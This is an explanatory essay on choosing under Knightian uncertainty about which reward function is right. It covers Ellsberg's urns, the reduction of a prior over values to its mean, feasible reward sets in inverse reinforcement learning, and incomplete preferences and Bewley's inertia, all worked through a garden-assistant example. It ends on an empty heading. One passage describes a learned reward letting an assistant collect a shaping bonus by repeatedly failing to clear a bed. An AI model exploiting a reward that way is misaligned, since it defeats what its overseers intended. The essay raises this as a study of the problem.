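# Reward functions under Knightian uncertainty: choosing when values are ambiguous

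## Reward functions, probabilities and Knightian uncertainty

A reward function assigns each state or outcome a number for how good it is. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act from rewards, use reward functions to specify goals. Economists and philosophers represent a person's preferences in much the same way, with a utility function. The standard theory starts from one such function, and when it is unclear which function is right, the standard approach is to assign probabilities to the candidates and average over them. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which no one can justify a single probability distribution. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about values has several candidate reward functions and no defensible way to weigh one against another, and it often cannot postpone its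 decision.

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, define by six things: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function r, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, possibly at random. Following a policy produces a course of events s0, a0, s1, a1 and so on, where s stands for states and a for actions, and the return of that course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards:

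r(s0, a0) + γ·r(s1, a1) + γ²·r(s2, a2) + …

The expected value of the policy, V(π, r), is the average of this return over all possible courses of events, each weighted by its probability under π. An optimal policy is one with the highest V. With a single decision, for example, an action that yields a reward of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has an expected value of 3.

Adding up rewards over time is a modelling choice, and the main result below depends on it. In *Dynamic Programming*, Sargent and Stachurski (2024) present the expected discounted sum as one example of a lifetime reward and also cover more elaborate ways of combining rewards.

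*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) splits expected utility theory into a utility function over consequences, a probability function over events, and a norm of maximising the probability-weighted average of utility. Either function can be in doubt, and Knight's distinction concerns the probabilities.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He wanted to explain why profit persists when perfect competition should drive it to zero. Firms can pool measurable risks or insure against them, so he attributed profit to unmeasurable uncertainty.

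Knight described three sources of probabilities. Some follow from general principles, as with a fair die. Others come from statistics on a large class of similar cases, as with fire insurance. The rest are what he called estimates, for which there is no valid basis for sorting cases into classes. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can make calculations and reach a judgement, but the case is so nearly unique that it makes no sense to ask how often similar judgements turn out wrong. Knight allowed that the difference between statistics and estimates is one of degree.

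He also held that the distinction makes no difference to how people act in an isolated decision. He wrote that someone who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would in practice have to bet as if the chances were equal. If that is right, unmeasurable uncertainty exists but doesn't affect such decisions, because everyone acts on some probability anyway.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, put almost exactly this case to people and got a different answer. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in a proportion the bettor does not know. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each, and the bettor has checked. A winning bet pays $100 and a losing bet pays nothing. People typically do not mind which colour they bet on within one urn, but most prefer Urn II to Urn I, whether the bet is on red or on black.

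Suppose such a bettor assigns probability p to drawing red from Urn I, and therefore 1 − p to drawing black. Preferring to bet on red from Urn II implies that p < 0.5, while preferring to bet on black from Urn II implies that 1 − p < 0.5, or p > 0.5. No p can satisfy both inequalities. Changing how much the bettor values money doesn't remove the contradiction, because every bet has the same two prizes. A small minority prefer the unknown urn for both colours, which leads to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed.

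Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than black, while the second implies the reverse, since yellow is included in both bets. This pattern violates the sure-thing principle, an axiom in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, which derives a person's probabilities from their choices. Under this principle, if two options pay the same in some event (here, yellow), the size of that common payment should not affect the choice between them.

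Ellsberg's own evidence was answers to hypothetical questions, gathered outside any controlled experiment. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, reports that later experiments confirmed the tendency but found that it is not universal. With ten possible colours instead of two, people lean towards the unknown urn. The harder dispute is over whether the usual choices are mistakes. The economist Paul Samuelson said he would not make them. Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, was tempted by them but thought that people needed more training in the axioms. Anyone free to pick the colour can also toss a coin to decide between red and black, which makes the chance of winning from Urn I exactly one half whatever the urn contains. Ellsberg ruled this out by never letting people choose colour and urn together. But a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, reconsidered their choices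 in the light of the axioms and stood by them. This makes it hard to dismiss the choices as slips, though it does not prove them rational.

Ellsberg called what the probabilities leave out "ambiguity", a quality that depends on the amount of information, its reliability and whether it agrees. Plentiful information can still be ambiguous if it conflicts. Economists now use "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty" almost interchangeably, though the idea that it should affect choices owes more to Ellsberg than to Knight. A common model replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them, called a credal set. For Urn I, the set might contain every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7, as in an example of Hill's. A cautious bettor who scores each bet by its lowest expected value in the set then scores a bet on either colour at 0.3 for Urn I and 0.5 for Urn II, which reproduces the usual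 choices.

### What will happen and what is good

Participants in these experiments know what is good. They prefer a hundred dollars to nothing and are uncertain only about the colour of a ball. Hill's survey accordingly holds the utility function fixed throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses problems with utility, such as goods that are hard to compare, but treats them as a separate challenge from imprecise probabilities.

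Knight held that a producer has to foresee both the quantity and quality of goods the work will yield and what people will want by the time the goods are ready. This is close to the distinction between uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about rewards. The parallel is imperfect because future demand is a fact about what will happen, which producers eventually learn from the market. An agent unsure which reward function is right can know every physical consequence of its actions and still not know which of them to bring about. Work on learning rewards from human behaviour often studies this kind of situation. In the problems that Schwarzer and colleagues describe, the agent typically has access during training to the whole decision process except for the reward function.

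Decision theory can accommodate this kind of doubt by treating "r1 is the right reward function" and "r2 is the right reward function" as two states of the world, like "the ball is red" and "the ball is black". Each action is then a bet whose payoff depends on the state, and the mathematics of the urns carries over. However, a draw from the urn settles a bet, while possibly nothing will ever settle which values were right. The payoffs in different states also come from different reward functions, so they need a common scale before anyone can average them, whereas the urn payoffs were all in dollars.

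### The garden

For example, an assistant is looking after a garden and has to act while the owner is unreachable. It knows how to carry out each of three options and exactly what the garden will look like afterwards, but it doesn't know what the owner values in a garden. One candidate reward function, r1, scores the garden by its use to people, and the other, r2, by what it offers to nature. We assume for now that the two share a scale.

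| Option | r1 (use) | r2 (nature) | Expected value with weight w on r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: build a playground | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B: leave it wild | 0 | 8 | 8(1 − w) |
| C: do half of each | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A Bayesian assigns probability w to r1 being right and 1 − w to r2, then picks the option with the highest expected value. B is best when 8(1 − w) > 5, or w < 0.375. A is best when 10w > 5, or w > 0.5. Between those two values, C is best. Choosing at random between options doesn't help a Bayesian, because the expected value of a lottery is an average of the options' expected values and so can't exceed the highest of them.

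So any w yields an answer, and the answer is unique except at the two thresholds. Knight's advice to treat unknown chances as equal gives w = 0.5, which is one of those thresholds. There, A and C are both worth 5 and B is worth 4, so any change in w, however small, decides whether the playground covers the whole plot or half of it.

### Why a prior over values reduces to its mean

A shorter way to reach the same answer is to average the two reward functions and then choose as if the average were the true one. With w = 0.4, A scores 4, B scores 4.8 and C scores 5 under the mean reward function, so the assistant picks C. This works for any number of candidate reward functions and any number of steps, provided the assistant can't learn more about values along the way.

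To see why, let the candidates be r1, …, rn, with prior probabilities p1, …, pn, and define the mean reward function m by

m(s, a) = p1·r1(s, a) + … + pn·rn(s, a).

Fix any policy π. The transition probabilities are the same whichever candidate is right, and nothing the agent observes bears on which one that is. Each course of events therefore has the same probability under π in every case. Call it P(h), for a course of events h. The expected value of π under candidate ri is

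V(π, ri) = Σ P(h) · [ri(s0, a0) + γ·ri(s1, a1) + …],

with the sum running over all h. Multiply by pi and add up over the candidates. Because P(h) does not depend on i, and because the return is a plain weighted sum of rewards, the averaging can move inside the brackets, where it turns each ri into m:

p1·V(π, r1) + … + pn·V(π, rn) = V(π, m).

The change of order is valid when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. For a continuous prior, an integral replaces the sum over candidates. The equation holds for every policy, so the prior and its mean give the same ranking of all policies.

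*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity to show that the policy optimal for the mean reward also minimises expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy under the true reward function. In the garden with w = 0.4, an assistant who knew the owner's values would get 10 or 8, depending on those values, for an average of 8.8. Expected regret is therefore 4.8 for A, 4.0 for B and 3.8 for C. Because all three are measured against the same 8.8, ranking them by expected regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected reward.

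The proof needs both conditions. If the owner may call tomorrow, a policy can wait for the call and act on it, and no single mean reward function captures the value of waiting. Uncertainty about values must also be independent of uncertainty about facts. If a garden left wild were more likely to flourish in the cases where the owner cares about nature, P(h) would vary with the candidate reward function, and the average over candidates could not be moved inside the expectation over h.

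The mean reward function is also not an estimate of what the owner values. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a similar finding about rewards inferred from demonstrations, that the optimal policy for the mean of the inferred distribution can differ from the demonstrator's behaviour. An owner with values r1 would build the playground, and an owner with values r2 would leave the garden wild. Neither would choose option C, which does half of each. C is still the right choice for a Bayesian at w = 0.4, as a compromise between two possible sets of values, only one of which the owner holds.

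After the reduction, doubt about which reward function is right no longer affects behaviour. An assistant unsure between r1 and r2, with w = 0.4, behaves exactly like one that is certain the three options are worth 4, 4.8 and 5. The same is true of the urns. For a single bet, a prior over the contents of Urn I matters only through the average chance of red, so a Bayesian whose average is one half has no reason to prefer Urn II. The Bayesian's prior can still reflect the thinner evidence about Urn I, for instance in how far the next few draws would shift the estimate, but as Hill points out, this does not affect the choice.

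The reduction fails under Knightian uncertainty about values, because without a single prior there is no single mean. Suppose the assistant knows only that w lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The mean reward function for A, B and C then ranges from (3, 5.6, 5) at w = 0.3 to (6, 3.2, 5) at w = 0.6, and each option is best for some values of w in that range. The assistant can't choose by maximising expected value unless it adds a further rule, such as guarding against the worst case. Taking the midpoint, w = 0.45, would restore a single mean and make C the best option, but the assistant has no better grounds for 0.45 than for 0.35, which would make B the best.

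## Why one probability distribution over values may not be available

The assistant in the garden knew only that the weight w on r1 lay between 0.3 and 0.6. Several situations could produce this range with the same candidate set, but w would mean something different in each. The owner may have settled values, but everything the assistant has seen the owner do fits r1 and r2 equally well. In that case w is a degree of belief. Or the owner may never have settled what the garden is for, so no fact makes either function the right one, and it is hard to say what w measures at all. Or the garden may have two owners, one with values r1 and one with values r2, and the assistant knows both sets of values exactly. Then w is the first owner's share of influence, and further evidence about what either owner wants will not reveal it.

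The meaning of worst-case reasoning changes too. Suppose the assistant scores each option by the lower of its two values. A and B both score 0 and C scores 5, so it chooses C and does half of each. If there is one owner whose values are hidden, this choice is cautious, because it protects the owner against a wrong guess. If there are two owners, the assistant has nothing to guess, but the choice is fair because it avoids giving one owner everything and the other nothing. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that applied alignment methods usually pool many people's preferences and so overlook how contested human values are. They would rather have people agree on the standards each AI system must meet.

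When the owner is undecided, it is disputed whether the worst case should matter. No hidden fact could make the playground a mistake, and there is no second owner to treat unfairly. Someone might still favour C because it is tolerable however the owner's values develop, which treats the owner's possible future selves rather like two owners. Someone else might say that all three options are fine because there is nothing to get wrong.

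### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually by assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so. Even a record of what the person would do in every situation fits more than one reward function.

The simplest reason is that a constant reward function, which gives every state and action the same number, makes every policy optimal and so fits whatever the person does. Rescaling is another reason. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines it as replacing r with αr + β, where α is positive. This changes the value of every policy from V to αV + β/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. However, rescaling one candidate reward function and not another can change how an agent trades them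 off, as the section on decision rules explains.

A less obvious transformation is potential shaping. Pick any bounded function Φ that gives each state a number, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from a state s to the next state s′. Over a whole course of events the additions come to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + … = −Φ(s0).

Every term except the first cancels with a neighbouring term. No policy can influence the starting state, so all policies gain or lose the same amount in expectation.

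Suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ is 10 when a flower bed is clear and 0 when it is overgrown. Clearing the bed earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Each later step with the bed clear incurs a penalty of 1, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The discounted sum of these penalties is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which exactly cancels the bonus. The owner would therefore act the same with or without these terms, so nobody could tell from watching whether the owner's reward function includes them.

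The difference can matter later, because two functions that agree completely about behaviour in one environment can lead to very different behaviour in another. Suppose the learned function assigns the 9 to the act of clearing, and the spade has since gone blunt, so that the bed stays overgrown however hard the assistant digs. The assistant can then collect 9 at every step for trying and failing to clear the bed.

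Researchers call the set of all reward functions consistent with observed behaviour the feasible reward set. For a demonstrator who follows an optimal policy πE, it contains every r for which

V(πE, r) ≥ V(π, r) for every policy π.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) also gives a version for imperfect demonstrators, in which r belongs to the set if the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy under r lies between two known bounds. For an optimal demonstrator, the set is convex, so any weighted average of two feasible functions is also feasible. This is because V is linear in r and each comparison is a linear inequality. The feasible set is the kind of candidate set this report is about, since the evidence rules out every function outside it but does not rank the ones inside.

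### Values and mistakes

These definitions take for granted how well the demonstrator plans. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour cannot establish this either. A person's actions depend on both a reward function and a planner, meaning the person's way of turning a reward function into actions, but an observer sees only the actions. An owner who mows the meadow every week might value a lawn and plan well, value a meadow and reliably do the worst thing for it, or value nothing in particular and mow out of habit. No experiment on behaviour can separate the first two explanations, because maximising r and minimising −r lead to the same action in every situation.

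Preferring the simpler explanation does not solve this problem, because a description of someone who minimises −r is little more than two minus signs longer than a description of someone who maximises r. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report the result, a preference for simple models of human decision-making cannot rule out that people always act against their own preferences.

Nobody believes that people are like that, but the argument matters because ordinary mistakes raise the same problem in a milder form. Behaviour alone cannot show which acts are mistakes. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* imagines ideal conditions for learning a utility function from behaviour, with unlimited computing power and the ability to put a person into any simulated situation, complete with fake memories. Even so, the discussion beneath it concludes that a learner needs a good model of human error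 to do better than people do for themselves. One participant suggests trusting only what people say about how they want their lives to go, but concedes that people can be wrong about that too. Looking inside the brain would add evidence, but someone would still have to decide which parts of it count as values.

### Choosing a policy from the feasible set

In recent work, Lazzati and Metelli start from the feasible set and consider how an agent should act in one environment after watching an expert in another. Some methods pick any feasible reward function, in the hope that it is close to the expert's. Lazzati and Metelli consider this too optimistic. Another method chooses the policy whose largest shortfall across the feasible set is smallest. They consider this too conservative, and the policy is generally hard to compute. The method also needs an arbitrary limit on the size of rewards.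 Without one, the largest shortfall is infinite for every policy, because multiplying a feasible function by any positive number gives another feasible function.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over the feasible set, which needs a prior. The usual prior treats all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 as equally likely. They prove that in some environments this prior makes certain policies more likely than others to be optimal, before the agent has seen anything. For example, suppose a gardener can either pave a plot or dig it, and after digging can plant beans or roses. If the values of the three results are independent and uniform, paving is best with probability 1/3 and digging with probability 2/3, even though the prior treats the three results alike.

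They therefore construct priors under which every policy of the relevant kind is equally likely to be the expert's. As in the previous section, averaging reduces to planning with a mean reward function. For an optimal expert, this function gives 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 to every other action there. In their simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, they reversed the arrow controls in the new environment, and the resulting policies resembled attempts to replay the expert's actions. If the expert pressed "right" in a cell, the function still rewards pressing "right" there, even though "right" now leads left. Averaging evenly over everything the behaviour leaves open therefore produces something close to imitation, which is a defensible default but does not recover what the expert was trying to achieve.

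Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, try to shrink the set of possible reward functions instead. They combine several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared upper limit on how far they fall short of optimal, and keep only the reward functions that respect every limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and it shrinks the set if the new demonstrator does enough that the others didn't and the declared limit is tight enough.

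One experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The score was how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward function, so 0 is perfect. The average shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. A standard alternative, which fits one reward function to all the demonstrations at once, stayed near 0.55. A second experiment used a small language model trained on arithmetic tasks with five simulated demonstrators, each competent with one of five tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard alternative averaged 32%, which is worse than chance.

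Several partial demonstrations can greatly narrow the set of candidate reward functions. However, the constant reward function remains in the set no matter how many demonstrators there are, so Kim and colleagues have to add a rule for choosing within it. They pick the function that most favours the demonstrators over some policy already known, or assumed, to be much worse. The declared limits also come from outside the data, and where nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues treat them as settings to tune. Both the rule and the limits supply information about how wrong people are, which Armstrong and Mindermann show cannot be obtained from behaviour alone.

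The method also assumes that the demonstrators share one set of values. If one owner builds a playground, another leaves the garden wild, and both choices count as optimal, the joint set contains only reward functions under which the two options tie for best, which describes neither owner's values. Differences between demonstrators' values are a reason to keep several candidate reward functions, but intersecting the feasible sets would hide those differences.

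### When there is no fact to find

Armstrong also holds that human values are partly constructed. A persuasive enough AI could lead people to value almost anything. Even without one, a person's later values depend on which experiences and arguments they happen to encounter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly describe preferences as often incomplete and constructed from reasons and values. On this view, someone who knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains could still find that no single reward function represents a person's values.

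Participants in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* disagree about how much a person's values depend on circumstance. One points out that different life experiences would produce a different person with different values. Another expects that, for at least some people, the order in which they meet new arguments will rarely change what they care about most. One could still insist that a right answer exists by ranking every possible sequence of actions, taking the best one, and calling any function under which it is optimal the true utility function. But the ranking requires many difficult judgements, and whether those have uniquely correct answers is the original question.

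Armstrong's proposal starts from a puzzle about how to measure how bad it would be to choose the wrong moral theory. Suppose an AI following one theory would create a trillion trillion people with superb lives, and an AI following another would create a trillion people with even better ones. By the standards of either theory, the other's outcome could be a million times worse than its own. Choosing the wrong theory would then be a disaster, and almost any gamble to avoid it would be worthwhile. Yet both outcomes seem very good to most people now, and Armstrong would not accept a 99.9999% chance of human extinction to get the AI to choose the better theory.

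He suggests keeping a set of plausible reward functions and never letting the probability of any of them fall below a fixed floor. Suppose the floor is 0.1, and the assistant begins with w = 0.5, then sees evidence twenty times as likely under r1 as under r2. Bayes' rule would cut the probability of r2 to 1/21, or about 0.05, but the floor keeps it at 0.1. The playground then has a value of 9, and more evidence for r1 cannot raise it, because r2, under which the playground is worth nothing, keeps a tenth of the weight.

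A floor by itself still leaves one distribution at any given time. But if the floor is all that anyone can justify, every w from 0.1 to 0.9 is admissible, and the result is a set of candidate distributions with Knightian uncertainty.

One objection comes from the theory of repeated choices. If an agent never gives up on a wrong option, its total loss grows in proportion to time. This objection is decisive if the owner has definite but hidden values, because the assistant would refuse to learn what the evidence shows. But the losses can only be counted against a true reward function, and Armstrong denies that one exists when values are partly indeterminate. He also intends the floor for judging how good different moralities are, not for training the AI or guiding its decisions. An AI that acted on such a mixture could use vast resources on values that people might have had but don't.

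### The Bayesian case for a single prior

Bayesians reply that an agent should still have a prior. Nate Soares argues this in *Knightian uncertainty a rejection of the MMEU rule*, against a friend who preferred to maximise minimum expected utility, as the cautious bettor does with the urns. The argument needs several premises, some stronger than others.

One premise is that any choice reveals a trade-off. Soares points out that declining to bet is also a choice, so an agent is always betting on something. An assistant that leaves the garden wild acts as if w were at most 0.375, and one that does half of each acts as if w were between 0.375 and 0.5. The assistant might as well choose w explicitly and check that the value is sensible.

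A pattern of choices may not fit any single weighting of the reward functions, even though each choice on its own fits a range of weights. Suppose that adding a sandpit is worth +6 under r1 and −5 under r2, while adding a pond is worth −5 under r1 and +6 under r2. Let w be the weight on r1. An assistant that allows every w from 0.3 to 0.6 and looks at the lowest expected value declines the sandpit on its own (−1.7) and the pond on its own (−0.6), but accepts the two together because they are worth +1 under both functions. No single w fits all three decisions, because the sandpit is worth adding when w is above 5/11 and the pond when w is below 6/11, so at least one of them has a positive expected value for any w.

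Soares answers that a Bayesian could behave like this too, but only with very odd beliefs or preferences, such as being certain that nature will settle every ambiguity to the agent's disadvantage. He takes that as a reason to reject the behaviour, but he thereby concedes that choices need not reveal a sensible prior. Also, when someone must choose between options that cannot be compared, the choice may create a trade-off that did not exist before.

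Another premise is that a prior can express ignorance. *A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty* (2015) represents Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty through an agent's beliefs about a parameter that governs its future income, and finds that such uncertainty can produce precautionary behaviour. Soares says he handles imprecise probabilities by widening his error bars and expecting to change his mind. These adjustments can affect decisions that unfold over time, but they don't affect the choice of an assistant that cannot learn more about values before it acts, because that choice depends only on the mean of the prior.

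The mean depends on the prior, and priors that look equally neutral can have different means. With equal weights on r1 and r2, A and C tie at 5. Suppose the assistant splits usefulness to people into usefulness to children and usefulness to adults, and both give the three options the same scores as r1. Equal weights on the three candidates then put 2/3 on the r1 scores, and the playground wins with 6.7. If the assistant instead splits nature into birds and insects in the same way, only 1/3 falls on r1, and the wild garden wins with 5.3. The choice changes even though nothing about the owner has changed. A Bayesian can object that these are not three separate hypotheses, but someone then has to say how to count them correctly. Lazzati and Metelli found a more technical version of this difficulty, in which being neutral about rewards meant favouring some policies. Their own priors are neutral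 about policies in the environment where the expert acted, but may not be neutral in the new environment where the agent has to act.

The remaining premise is that ambiguity aversion is a bias. Some ambiguity aversion is surely sensible suspicion, since people who offer bets often know more than those who take them. Soares thinks most of the rest comes from confusing money with utility, and that caution belongs in the utilities. He would give up a dollar of expected winnings to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $898, but a utility function that counts large losses heavily already explains that choice. He also argues that guarding against the worst probabilities does not make an agent safe. In his Game of Drawers, a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. Drawer A has the higher expected value in the worse box,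 so a player who guards against that box chooses drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100.

The example does show that the rule guards against one kind of uncertainty and not the rest. But a Bayesian who knew that the box was the worse one, and who valued money in the same way, would also take drawer A. The example counts against only one decision rule, and an agent can drop that rule and still have no prior. Putting caution into the utilities helps even less here, because an assistant that doesn't know which reward function is right doesn't know the utilities. Calling the aversion a bias assumes that Savage and others were wrong to stand by Ellsberg's choices.

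Soares's deeper objection is that the rule treats uncertainty as part of the world when it is really in the agent's head. This objection is strongest when the owner has definite but hidden values, because w then describes the assistant's ignorance, and a rough prior may well be better than none. With two owners, there really are two sets of values and nothing is unknown, so giving r1 a probability of 0.5 would misdescribe the situation. An undecided owner's values are indeterminate rather than unknown, so there is no fact about which function is right for a probability to describe. A Bayesian can still use weights, but they are then a decision about how much each candidate should count, and must be justified differently from a belief.

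A compromise would be to keep a set of distributions but treat some as better supported than others. In a discussion of *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, one participant holds that each probability function in such a set is only one admissible way to represent the evidence and carries no further information. Another thinks this is open to question. If some distributions do have more support, the assistant could lean towards w = 0.45 over w = 0.31 without settling on a single number.

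How much this matters depends on the width of the set. *'We simply do not know'* distinguishes pure Knightian uncertainty from the bounded kind, where a probability is known only to lie within some band, and notes that a very narrow band is close to ordinary risk. In the garden example, the choice depends on where the band falls. If w lies between 0.40 and 0.45, C is best throughout and the assistant loses nothing by leaving w imprecise. If w lies between 0.35 and 0.40, the band is just as narrow, but the assistant can't tell whether B or C is better.

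## Incomplete preferences as sets of reward functions

Bayesians who argue that every choice reveals a trade-off rely on the completeness axiom, which says that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. An agent with incomplete preferences does neither for some pairs. Suppose the garden assistant ranks one option above another only when both candidate reward functions agree. It then can't rank the playground (A) against the wild garden (B), because r1 gives A 10 and B 0, while r2 gives A 0 and B 8.

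Having no ranking between two options is different from finding them equally good, and a small improvement to one of them shows the difference. A+ is the playground with a hedge around it, which gives children shade and birds a place to nest. It scores 11 under r1 and 1 under r2, so it is better than A under both. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B. But under r2, B scores 8 and A+ scores only 1, so A+ and B remain unranked. Philosophers call this test sweetening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to a choice between a military career and the priesthood, where a slightly higher military salary need not make the military career the better choice. Elliott Thornley relies on the same insensitivity to small improvements in a proposal for AI agents that accept shutdown.

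Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Some hold that one option is always better, or the two are tied, and people can't tell which. That fits an owner with hidden values, and probabilities can again represent the uncertainty. Others hold that "better" is vague here, that no comparison exists, or that the options stand in a fourth relation, called parity. Any of these might fit an owner who has never settled what the garden is for. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, adds that more thought may not make preferences precise. A graduate deciding whether to enter medical school may have no precise view of how attractive a physician's life is, and reflection cannot make up for the missing experience.

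### The multi-utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent maximises the expected value of a single utility function if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. A lottery here is a probability distribution over outcomes. Completeness is one of the axioms. Writing p ≽ q for "p is at least as good as q", the other three are:

- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ s, then p ≽ s.
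- Independence: p ≽ q exactly when a lottery giving p with probability α and s otherwise is at least as good as one giving q with probability α and s otherwise, for every s and every α above 0 and up to 1.
- Continuity: if p1 ≽ q1, p2 ≽ q2 and so on, and the two sequences of lotteries approach p and q, then p ≽ q.

Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. If p is better than q, his utility function gives p the higher expected value, but p can also have the higher expected value without being better. In the garden, r1 + r2 is such a function. It gives A 10 and B 8, although A and B are unranked. Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that an agent that maximises such a function never picks an option when a better one is available. But the function alone doesn't show which pairs the agent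 leaves unranked.

A set of functions does preserve that information. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the theorem for any compact metric space of outcomes, which includes any finite set. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, restate it as follows. Let E(u, p) be the expected value of u under lottery p, and assume that every lottery is at least as good as itself. Preferences then satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity exactly when there is a compact set U of continuous utility functions such that

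p ≽ q if and only if E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U.

With finitely many outcomes, this follows from a geometric argument. Each lottery is a list of probabilities, and independence implies that whether p ≽ q depends only on the difference p − q. The differences for which p ≽ q, together with their positive multiples, form a convex cone, because independence and transitivity imply that the sum of any two members is also a member. Continuity makes the cone closed. Any closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to a utility function that gives p at least as much expected utility as q exactly when p − q lies in that half-space. These functions make up U.

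Different sets can describe the same cone, so U is not unique. Two sets of utility functions give the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger collection by adding constants, taking all weighted sums with non-negative weights, and including limits. The assistant could therefore add 0.4·r1 + 0.6·r2 to its candidate set, or replace r2 with 100·r2, without changing any unanimous ranking. Incomplete preferences therefore do not determine how r1 and r2 compare in scale.

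The theorem also extends the earlier result that a prior over values reduces to its mean. Suppose again that the assistant can't learn about values. A set of distributions over reward functions then gives it the same preferences as the set of their means. For example, suppose it knows only that the weight w on r1 lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Expected values are linear in w, so an option is at least as good for every permitted w if it is at least as good at both ends. The assistant therefore has the same preferences as one with just two candidates, the mean reward functions at w = 0.3 and w = 0.6. All three options are still unranked against one another, but the narrower range makes a path worth +3 under r1 and −1 under r2 an improvement, by 0.2 at w = 0.3 and 1.4 at w = 0.6.

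Someone can also build the set directly from the available comparisons. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, keep every utility function that fits a partial ranking of outcomes and a partial ranking of how strong the preferences are. For example, an owner prefers a fountain to a pond and a pond to bare ground, and cares more about getting from bare ground to a pond than from a pond to a fountain. If bare ground scores 0 and the fountain 1, the pond can score anything between 0.5 and 1. Rankings may be incomplete because an observer has too little data or because the agent's own preferences have gaps. Jansen and colleagues distinguish these cases but use the same kind of set for both.

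### Bewley's model and the status quo

Truman Bewley applied the same idea to uncertainty about facts in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), which first circulated in 1986. In his model, an agent has one utility function and a closed convex set Π of probability distributions over states of the world. One option is better than another if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in Π.

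Bewley's theory explains why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. Suppose one gardener puts the chance of frost between 0.3 and 0.6, and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.8. Because their ranges overlap, they can't find odds that both like, whereas two Bayesians with different probabilities always could.

Unanimity often leaves the agent with several options, so Bewley also assumes inertia: the agent keeps to the status quo unless an alternative is better. Without this assumption, choices between unranked options would be arbitrary, and a series of them could form a money pump, in which the agent pays to end up back where it started.

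The status quo is hard to define for someone who could have planned a whole life in advance. Bewley offers three versions. In the first, an option appears that the agent had given probability zero, and the status quo is whatever the agent was planning before then. In the second, the agent foresees new options but uses them only if every plan that ignored them would be worse than some other plan. He proves that such a plan exists and that no other plan is better. The third is looser and allows for people who can't plan for everything. They make approximate plans and abandon them only when they judge it necessary for an improvement.

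Bewley claims that rationality permits inertia, not that it requires it. On his view, rational people act to further the goals they have, but rationality doesn't determine the choices those goals leave open. If every choice were treated as pursuing a preference, people acting under threat would count as doing what they want.

If the garden assistant applied inertia to values, it would carry out whichever of the three plans the owner had left it, because no alternative is better under both r1 and r2. This avoids undoing the owner's decisions on weak grounds. But the result depends on history, so the assistant would build a playground that the owner pencilled in years ago and then forgot about.

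### Indecision about beliefs and about tastes

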